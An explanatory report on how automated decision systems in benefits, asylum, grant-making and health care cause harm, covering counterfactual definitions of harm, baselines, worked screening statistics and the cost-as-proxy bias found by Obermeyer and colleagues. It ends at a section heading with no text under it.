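# Making automated decision systems less harmful, and finding out why harm persists

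## How automated decisions are made and how they hurt people

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that produces scores or recommendations that someone else uses to make them. Governments and companies use these systems to decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a medical treatment, and whom to investigate. Some systems consist of a few rules that a clerk could apply by hand. Others use statistical models or large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person may check every result, a sample of them, or none.

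Definitions of automated decision-making vary in how much human involvement they allow. *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025), a literature survey for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counts only results that a machine produces "without the direct involvement of a human being". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even one that only shows a score or summary to the officer who makes the final decision. It excludes software that applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The wider definition is more useful for studying harm, because a person refused by an officer over a bad score is no better off than one refused by the software outright. Even a plain legal criterion can hurt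 people when the data about them are wrong.

### Rules, scores and language models

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian government agencies, gives the example of software that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, issued its first notice under another rule-based scheme in October 2026. Under this scheme, banks check claimants' accounts against eligibility rules on savings and time spent abroad, and flag accounts that may breach them. The DWP said in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and that nobody can decide a person's entitlement on that information alone.

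A learned score comes from a rule that an algorithm derives from data, rather than one a person writes. Developers run the algorithm over past cases with known outcomes, and it finds the combinations of features that went with each outcome. The resulting model turns a new case into a number. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that since May 2022 the DWP has used such a model to score requests for advances of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and to send the high-risk requests to a caseworker. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department has since begun testing a model that picks existing claims for review, with staff still making the decisions.

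Officials use the text that language models produce in very different ways. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the official who decides the claim. It reached all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* points out that such a tool writes new text instead of retrieving existing text, so it can reframe or omit facts that matter to the claim. In the United States, a language model came much closer to deciding. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They adopted the answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants, as Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government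 by AI*. A federal court found the cuts unconstitutional in May 2026. It rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from the chatbot's output because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

### From target to appeal

A learned system starts with a target, the quantity its developers want it to predict. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that wants to lend profitably. The bank takes repayment as its target and gathers the card transactions and credit histories of past customers, only some of whom repaid. A learning algorithm finds the patterns of transactions that went with repayment and produces a model. For each new applicant, the model returns a probability of repayment, which is the applicant's score.

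To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Suppose a bank scores applicants by their risk of default and refuses anyone above 10%. An applicant at 9% gets the loan and an applicant at 11% does not, although their predicted risks are nearly the same. Data can inform the choice of threshold, but somebody at the bank has to weigh what a bad loan costs against how many good customers the bank is willing to turn away.

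The action comes next, and may be final (a refusal) or preliminary (a request for documents). In many systems, an officer then reviews the result and can confirm or replace it, and the person affected can appeal to someone else. Both safeguards depend on what people can see. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary that the decision maker reads. Software is also used in appeals. Eastern Eye reported in April 2026, in *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, that UK immigration judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions, though their instructions forbid its use for analysis. A language model may therefore have condensed the evidence twice before the final ruling.

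Fixed rules need no training data, and an agency that uses a language model may supply only a prompt, but both approaches still involve the same choices. In the grants case, the question to ChatGPT set the target, a connection with DEI, and the words "at all" set a very low threshold. A whaling museum met that threshold because it hoped to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience.

Caetano and colleagues observe that a staff member who keeps making the same error can affect only a limited number of people, whereas a single fault in an automated system can affect every customer at once. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

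### Kinds of harm

Ezzell sorts the harms in the literature into four groups. Loss of opportunity covers jobs, housing, education, insurance and social benefits, for example when a hiring tool rejects candidates based on their year of birth. Economic loss covers credit and prices, as when a lender refuses every resident of certain neighbourhoods. Social detriment is injury to a person's sense of worth or standing. It includes what lawyers call dignitary harm, such as the distress caused by a decision based on incorrect data. Loss of liberty or life includes prison sentences whose length depends on a score for the risk of reoffending, and harm to health, such as when software detects skin cancer less accurately on darker skin.

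Automated systems can harm people's health by keeping them from getting treatment. NarxCare, a US system of databases and algorithms, tracks patients' use of potentially addictive drugs and alerts doctors to people who may be hiding an opioid addiction. A mistaken alert can lead a doctor to refuse medication to a patient in severe pain. Caetano and colleagues cite a press account of a study in which 20% of the mistaken alerts were for cancer patients, who routinely see several specialists. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, now has an AI-driven prior authorization programme, under which a treatment must be approved beforehand to be paid for. Outsiders have had trouble learning how the programme works, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital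 rights group, went to court for information.

Some harms fall on a group and hardly show in any one case. A police force may be able to use a prediction to justify each patrol it sends to a minority neighbourhood, but together the patrols put residents under much heavier surveillance. In a milder example, the National Audit Office reported that the British model for benefit advances referred claimants aged 45 and over, and people who were not UK nationals, for review too often in 2024-25. Claimants could not have discovered this pattern from letters about their own cases.

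The law prohibits only some of these harms. Ezzell lists higher insurance premiums for people of colour as generally illegal, and higher car-insurance prices for night-shift workers as generally legal but unfair. She does not rank the harms, and she notes that several often occur together. She also cautions that an automated decision may still do less harm than a human one, depending on the baseline (the alternative to which the system is compared).

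### Harm and error

Even a perfectly accurate system can hurt people. In the case of the humanities grants, ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the killing of Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. This was arguably a correct answer to the staff's question, but the harm came from the question itself. The court held that the government could not end grants because they were connected with ideas it disliked or mentioned a particular race or sex. A harsh benefit rule can cause harm in the same way on a smaller scale. Software that stops a payment on the day a family's savings pass the legal limit has made no mistake, but the family still has less to live on.

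An error can be too small to harm anyone. When the DWP draws random samples of claims to estimate fraud and error, it counts a claim as incorrect even if the discrepancy is only 10p, according to the National Audit Office.

The harm from other errors is hard to judge from the outside. The Home Office's pilot found that 9% of the asylum summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and Open Rights Group found higher error rates in later spot checks, which covered 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Illingworth gives 45 failures among 203 summaries that the Home Office checked, or 22%. A failure rate counts a wrong date, which may change nothing, the same as a missing account of torture, which may lead to a person being refused asylum. It can therefore be a reason to investigate harm, but it cannot establish whether harm occurred.

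### A benefit-screening example

In a hypothetical case, an agency pays 100,000 benefit claims, and 2,000 of those payments are wrong. A system scores every claim and flags the 5,000 that score above its threshold. An officer reviews each flagged claim and asks the claimant for evidence. Through these reviews, officers find 1,200 of the wrong payments.

| | Wrongly paid | Correctly paid | Total |
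|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 94,200 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A false positive occurs when the system acts on a person when it should not have. Here there are 5,000 − 1,200 = 3,800, all correctly paid claimants who had to go through a review. A false negative occurs when the system should have acted but did not, and there are 2,000 − 1,200 = 800 of these. False negatives can hurt claimants as well as public finances, since an unnoticed overpayment may grow into a debt that the claimant later has to repay.

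Two rates describe the 3,800 wrongly flagged claims, and they give opposite impressions. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 24% (1,200 of 5,000), so roughly three in four people under review have done nothing wrong and received nothing in error. The false positive rate, the share of correctly paid claims that the system flags, is 3.9% (3,800 of 98,000), so an agency could truthfully announce that it leaves more than 96% of its correctly paid claimants alone. The low rate still produces thousands of needless reviews because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Even 3.9% of the correct claims is more than all 2,000 wrong ones. Halving the false positive rate would still leave 1,900 people under needless review.

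The system is still much better than random selection at finding wrong payments. If the agency picked 5,000 claims at random, it would expect to find 100 wrong payments, and the system finds twelve times as many. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the system's usefulness, because it classifies 95.4% of claims correctly, while a system that never flagged anyone would score 98%.

Real programmes produce similar proportions on a larger scale. In Britain's Targeted Case Review, staff and contractors re-examine existing Universal Credit claims, and they had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions reported in *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) that 243,600 of those claims, or 21%, were incorrect, including some that were underpaid. Reviewers found nothing wrong with the other 906,000 or so.

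The 21% is close to the 24% in the invented case, but the two figures reflect different levels of success at picking cases. In the invented case, only 2% of all claims are wrong. In Britain, a random sample for 2024-25 found that 24% of claims were incorrect, while that year's reviews found 20%, below the 24% that the DWP had expected. The department told the National Audit Office that the comparison has limits, because the reviews look for larger errors and the random sample counts anything from 10p upwards. That is a fair point about money saved, but it makes little difference to the people whom reviewers cleared.

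The burden such a review places on claimants has been described in outline, but nobody seems to have measured it. *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) argued early in the programme that taking part would burden claimants, many of them vulnerable, whatever the outcome. Claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years back, and can lose the benefit if they fail, according to *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* (Polish Express). The same article quotes Jed Meers, one of Tomlinson's co-authors, on the weeks of stress that people endure to prove that their payments were right all along. An agency cannot know beforehand which claims are correct, so it cannot avoid reviewing some correct ones, but it can change how many it reviews and how hard each review is on the claimant.

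The people who design a system should choose a target, a threshold and a form of review that serve the same public purpose while hurting fewer people, or hurting them less. If people are still getting hurt once the system is running, somebody has to find out who they are, which step in the chain caused the harm and what the agency owes them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to prepare for this during design, before any errors occur, by planning how to measure the scale of errors and correct them.

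## What counts as less harm

A designer can call one system less harmful than another only after defining harm and deciding how to measure it. The usual approach compares a person's situation after a decision with what it would have been otherwise. Philosophers worked on this comparison long before automated decisions became common, and statisticians later turned it into formulas that software can use. They disagree about whether the formulas lead to good decisions, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

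### The counterfactual comparative account

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Counterfactual harm is the size of her loss. If an agency wrongly stops a claimant's payment for a month, the harm includes the missed payment and any consequences of missing it, such as rent arrears.

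Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe the comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. They also point to a weakness in a rival view, held by some philosophers, that an action is harmful when it causes a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or disability. On that view, a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings arguably does no harm, because the winner is still rich. The comparative account counts the theft as harm because the winner would otherwise have had twice as much.

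### A formula for harm

To put a number on harm, Richens and colleagues start from three inputs. One is a utility function U, which scores how good each outcome is for the person affected. Another is a baseline action, written a₀ here, with which to compare the action taken. The last is a causal model, a set of equations for how a person's outcome depends on the action and on everything else about her. The harm of an action is then:

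h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y₀ = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

In this formula, a is the action taken, x is the person's circumstances beforehand, and y is the outcome that followed. Y₀ is the outcome she would have had under the baseline, and the sum runs over every value y* that Y₀ could take. Each term multiplies the probability of one such outcome by how much better it would have been for her. The "max" replaces the difference with zero whenever the baseline would have left her no better off. The formula for benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm and benefit of an action before anyone takes it.

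A theorem connects these quantities to ordinary expected utility:

E[U | a] − E[U | a₀] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

The gain in expected utility over the baseline is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. If an action moves a person from a utility of 5 to a utility of 3, the benefit is 0 and the harm is 2, so her utility changes by 0 − 2 = −2. The same subtraction works for every other pair of values, so it also works for the average.

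It follows that a system built to maximise expected utility is indifferent to harm as such. It will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit, even if different people receive the two. Richens and colleagues therefore propose a harm-penalized utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ (lambda) measures how averse the decision maker is to causing harm. At λ = 0, V is the ordinary utility. An action has to bring at least 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm, so at λ = 1 it has to bring at least two.

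### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

Their causal model gives each patient three traits, which are independent of one another. Half of all patients are robust enough to survive without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. These traits determine what happens to each patient under each option:

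| Per 100 patients, compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The theorem holds for both treatments, because 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1 both equal the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. The expected value of V is 0.8 for treatment 1 whatever λ is, and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so any aversion to harm favours treatment 1. At λ = 3, treatment 2 scores 0.5, the same as leaving patients untreated.

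Real choices seldom involve an exact tie, so the penalty usually means giving up some benefit. Richens and colleagues applied it to doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials and a baseline dose of zero. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the dose with the greatest effect, giving up 2% of that effect removed 90% of the expected harm. This result depends on the model's assumption that the same random terms apply to a patient at every dose, which trial data cannot confirm.

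Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example, a software assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment. Under a rule that penalises variance, the assistant never adds the $10, because the rule also penalises market swings that the assistant did not cause. If the penalty is large enough, the assistant cancels the investment. Under a sufficiently harm-averse rule, it adds the $10, which leaves the investor better off in every case.

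Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on observable actions and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some distribution shift (a change in how outcomes depend on actions). Standard machine learning objectives are of this kind. The result holds because two situations can have identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. An objective calculated from those statistics ranks the actions identically in both, so it must rank them wrongly in one. The theorem shows that such a shift exists, but not how often one occurs in practice.

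### What trial data can establish

A trial of the two treatments would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either one. It could not show whether the treatments differ in expected harm, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. Expected harm is the share of patients who would survive untreated but die under treatment.

The survival rates do limit how large that share can be. Out of 100 patients, 50 would survive untreated and 20 die under treatment. At most, all 20 deaths fall among the 50 robust patients, for a harm of 0.2. At the other extreme, all 20 fall among patients who would have died anyway, and the harm is 0. In symbols, with 1 for survival and 0 for death:

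max{0, P(Y₀ = 1) + P(Yₐ = 0) − 1} ≤ harm ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Yₐ = 0)}

Nathan Kallus worked on bounds of this kind in *What's the harm?* (2022), a paper on the share of people a treatment makes worse off. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) trace the underlying mathematics to Maurice Fréchet in 1935, and cite Fan and Park (2010) and Kallus for its use on treatment effects. Their critique, *Counterfactual Harm*, has the same main title as the 2022 paper by Richens and colleagues, who take their upper bound from Tian and Pearl (2000).

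The harms of 0 and 0.1 depend on assumptions about how the treatments work. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 because it is assumed either to cure a patient or to have no effect on the disease. The harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to be robust. If only robust patients were allergic, the harm would be 0.2, but the trial results would be the same.

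When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in place of the true harm. This keeps the decision maker within the chosen ratio of harm to benefit, but it can rule out options that do no harm. Both treatments would receive the same penalty of 0.2λ, and for any λ above 1.5 the rule would rank no treatment above either. It would then withhold treatment 1, which harms nobody and saves 30 patients in every 100. Rules learned from data under a limit on harm have the same problem (see the section on thresholds).

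Better information about people narrows the bounds. If a blood test could identify robust patients, researchers could report their results separately. In this example, those results would show that all robust patients survive treatment 1 while one in five dies under treatment 2. That would establish harms of 0 and 0.1 without any assumption about allergies. Real predictors are weaker. Sawant and Stensrud accept that such predictors can tighten the bounds for outcomes with two values, such as survival and death, but expect less improvement for outcomes on a continuous scale.

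Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers cannot work out from a system's behaviour alone how much harm its decisions cause according to its internal model. An outside auditor checking a system designed to avoid harm would therefore need access to that model.

### Averages instead of individuals

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, which exists when a new treatment has a lower expected utility than the current standard of care. This replaces the unobservable comparison with one between two averages, which a randomised trial can estimate directly. By this definition, neither treatment in the example above does harm compared with no treatment, because each raises the survival rate.

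Their main argument is that counterfactual harm can produce rankings that go in a circle. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Outcomes, with rank |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
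| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Between half and two-thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and between half and two-thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that adopted each new drug because it helped at least as many patients as it hurt would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up with a drug that is worse than no treatment by the same test.

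The circle arises because the test counts people without measuring how much each of them gains or loses. A patient who escapes death counts the same as one who escapes nausea. Sawant and Stensrud point this out themselves, and it limits their argument, because the formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. Under V, a hospital replaces its current treatment only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm. Every replacement therefore raises expected utility, so a series of replacements cannot lead back to the original treatment. The example is a good reason not to minimise the number of people harmed, but it does not undermine the harm-penalized utility.

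It does reveal a different problem with the penalty, which favours the status quo whether or not the status quo is good. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so with any λ above zero, whichever option the hospital already uses will beat the other two.

Using averages also requires judgement. Sawant and Stensrud try two other utility scales that keep the six outcomes in the same order. One ranks strong antibiotics first, with an expected utility of 6.0, followed by weak antibiotics at 5.0 and no treatment at about 4.2. The other reverses this ranking, with no treatment at about 6.7, weak antibiotics at 5.8 and strong antibiotics at 5.0. An agency therefore has to defend its utility scale whether it relies on averages or the harm formula.

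Their objection about evidence is harder to answer. Decision makers should not rely on an estimate of harm that depends on an assumption no trial can check. But some knowledge of causes doesn't come from trials. A doctor may know from pharmacology that a drug cannot make the disease worse, and a benefits agency knows that a payment stopped because its own officer stopped it. Where such knowledge is solid, ignoring it would mean treating a harmless option and a harmful one as equivalent.

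### Russian roulette and cash bail

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised another objection in *Russian roulette* (2025). *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes their example and replies to it. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7, and the second gun is the obvious choice.

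Suppose a rule gives full credit when the first gun spares a player whom the second would have killed, but only half credit in the reverse case. The first gun kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, independently. The second gun spares someone whom the first would have killed with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The first spares someone whom the second would have killed with probability 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42. Halving 6/42 gives 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so the rule ranks the first gun higher even though it is deadlier. The harm-penalized utility also favors the first gun if that gun is the baseline and λ is above 0.2.

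Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in another setting. In their example, a judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, and 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest if released, compared with 6/7 under bail. If each defendant's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably choose release, giving more weight to the harm the state causes by coercion than to the rearrests it prevents.

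The bail case shows that an asymmetric rule need not be absurd, but it is weak evidence that judges need counterfactuals. A judge who objects to coercion can subtract a fixed amount of utility for imposing bail. Bail improves the average by only 1/42, so subtracting any more than that leads to release, and the judge needs only the two average rates. Koch and colleagues mention ordinary utilities of this kind. The example also depends heavily on the independence assumption, though the same defendant's chances under bail and under release are surely related. If bail never caused a rearrest that release would have avoided, it would only prevent rearrests, and the asymmetric rule would recommend it.

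Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that counterfactual utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. One axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People who violate it are vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave them poorer.

Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are not incoherent in themselves. The violations appear when one ranks options only by the outcomes that people actually experience. If the description of each option also includes what would have happened under the alternatives, an expected counterfactual utility is an ordinary expected utility over a larger set of possibilities, so it satisfies all the axioms. The proof doesn't show that the preferences are wise, since a player who picks the deadlier gun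 can be perfectly consistent.

It also does not fully solve the practical problem of choosing among several options. Koch and colleagues show that circles can still appear when a decision maker compares real options two at a time. They also describe a method that scores every option against the full list at once. This method never produces a circle, but the order of two options can change when someone alters a third that nobody intends to choose.

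Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to replace each person's outcome with their chance of a good outcome. The second gun is then the better choice because it gives the player a higher chance of survival. Koch and colleagues object that the remedy is ambiguous. A rule defined only for life and death can be extended to probabilities in several ways, and in the roulette case one extension recommends the second gun and another the first. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the remedy makes the same recommendations between two options as some utility that doesn't use counterfactuals.

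Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Koch and Imai that trial data are always enough to calculate an expected counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for the outcome under each option. The harm-penalized utility is not additive, because harm depends on a combination of outcomes, such as surviving untreated and dying under treatment. When there are only two options, every additive utility ranks them in the same order as some ordinary utility. So for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to review a claim, if an agency can always evaluate a rule from trial data, an ordinary utility could produce the same recommendations. Counterfactual harm changes the recommendation only when the agency knows more about causes than trial data can show. With three or more options, additive counterfactual utilities can express preferences that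 ordinary ones cannot.

### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues let whoever applies the formula choose the baseline. This gives that person a lot of power, because any action has zero harm when compared with itself. If an agency uses its present system as the baseline, the system's calculated harm will be zero.

Using no action as the baseline can hide harm in benefit decisions. Richens and colleagues discuss a standard puzzle in which Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the baseline is that she gives him nothing, she has merely failed to benefit him. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the proper baseline is that she hands over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. A person with a legal right to a benefit is like the customer who has paid. If the agency wrongly refuses her claim, it should measure the harm against the payment she was owed, even though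 taking no action would also have left her without the money.

Professional standards can also serve as a baseline. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the expected harm relative to treatment 1 is 0.3. But if guidelines recommend treatment 2 and a patient given it dies of the allergic reaction, there is no harm relative to the guidelines. Richens and colleagues would instead compare that case with giving no treatment, which would have left the patient a 50% chance of living.

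Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed a rival definition of harm that in simple cases compares an action with the best available one. By this standard, the two treatments do equal harm. Out of every 100 patients, treatment 1 fails to save 16 whom treatment 2 would have saved, and 16 die on treatment 2 who would have lived on treatment 1, including the 10 who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues argue that medicine normally calls treatment 1's failures a lack of effectiveness rather than harm, and they reserve the comparison with the best action for doctors who could have known which action was best for the patient. The comparison is useful to a public agency because it shows how much harm a better design could have avoided.

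The benefit-screening example shows how much the verdict on a single system can vary. The system flags 5,000 of 100,000 claims, 3,800 of which were paid correctly. Suppose that each needless review of a correctly paid claimant counts as one unit of harm, and that officers previously reviewed 5,000 claims picked at random. Suppose also that an improved version could find the same 1,200 wrong payments while flagging only 2,800 correct claims, 2,500 of which the present system also flags.

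| Baseline | Needless reviews the system adds | Needless reviews it avoids | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 3,800 | 0 | 3,800 more |
| Random reviews by officers | 3,610 | 4,710 | 1,100 fewer |
| Improved version | 1,300 | 300 | 1,000 more |

The figures for random reviews are expected values. Officers would have picked 5% of claims at random, so they would have reviewed about 190 of the 3,800 wrongly flagged claimants anyway, along with about 4,710 of the 94,200 correctly paid claimants whom the system leaves alone. The agency doesn't need to estimate the comparison with the improved version, because it can run both versions on the same claims and count the differences. It is often easy to find out what another version of the software would have decided, but it is still hard to observe how a different decision would have affected a claimant's life.

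An agency could truthfully say that, compared with random reviews, its system spares 1,100 people a needless review, and a critic could also be right that it puts 1,000 more people through one than an improved version would. The first comparison helps to decide whether to go back to the old practice, and the second helps to decide whether to keep the current design. The current system still puts 3,800 people through needless reviews, and the agency should weigh that burden against what the reviews achieve.

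A penalty on harm can lead to a poor choice here, as it does in Russian roulette. With random reviews as the baseline and λ set at 0.5, the system scores 4,710 − 1.5 × 3,610 = −705, so on needless reviews alone the score favours returning to random selection. That would put 1,100 more correctly paid claimants through a review and find 1,100 fewer wrong payments. Extra weight on harm is reasonable when the alternative is to leave people alone. It is much harder to justify when the agency imposes the burden either way and only the people who bear it change. There may still be a reason to favour some of them, for instance if the system keeps selecting the same disadvantaged group.

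Comparing a system with earlier human practice can also hide harm that both cause. If officers would have wrongly refused the same claimant, the software leaves her no worse off than before, but she still goes without her money. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. Their usual example is a thief who robs a man moments before a second thief would have. Richens and colleagues handle it by measuring the direct effect of the first theft while holding fixed the fact that the second thief stole nothing. The same problem arises in deciding whether a particular past decision caused a particular injury. For a wrongful refusal, correct payment is again the better baseline, because the claimant's loss then counts no matter who else would have refused her.

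## Choosing what the system predicts and what it learns from

Somebody has to decide what a system will predict before anyone can compare two versions of it for harm. In the benefit-screening example, the agency wants to find wrong payments, but it could count any discrepancy as wrong, or only overpayments above £500, or only deliberate fraud. A claimant with irregular earnings may often be a few pounds out without cheating. She will get a high score if the target is any discrepancy and a low one if it is fraud. Testing the model may not reveal that the target was poorly chosen, because developers usually test a model against the target they chose.

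Developers often use a proxy because nobody can observe the outcome that matters. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the proxies in eight systems. COMPAS, an American tool for bail decisions, is meant to predict the risk a defendant poses before trial, but it predicts re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. A child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to predict maltreatment, but it predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals. Re-arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so a model can predict it well and still overestimate the danger from people in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

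### Health-care costs as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems use to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Ideally, a hospital would offer its limited places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software to predict who they are.

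Outsiders rarely see how commercial software works, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

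The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at any given score, Black patients were sicker, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more active chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

This is because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including discrimination by doctors, lower trust in the health system, and transport, work and childcare problems that keep poorer patients from seeking care. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how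 ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably produce a smaller increase, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the same year that the algorithm was meant to predict.

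A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target, and looked at the top 3% of scores under each:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
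| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three targets would be defensible, and the model trained on each one also predicted the other two reasonably well. But predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of the selected group who were Black.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

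The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the training method or the other data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped the manufacturer would include such improvements in a later version. In 2023, Wang and colleagues, whose case studies covered only systems still in use, identified the software as Optum's ImpactPro and still listed health-care costs as its target.

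A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the problem of missing diagnoses when predicting acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Whether a patient gets a definitive test depends partly on the doctor's judgement and the hospital's resources, so even a well-chosen target may be missing for many patients.

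### Learning only from the cases that somebody checked

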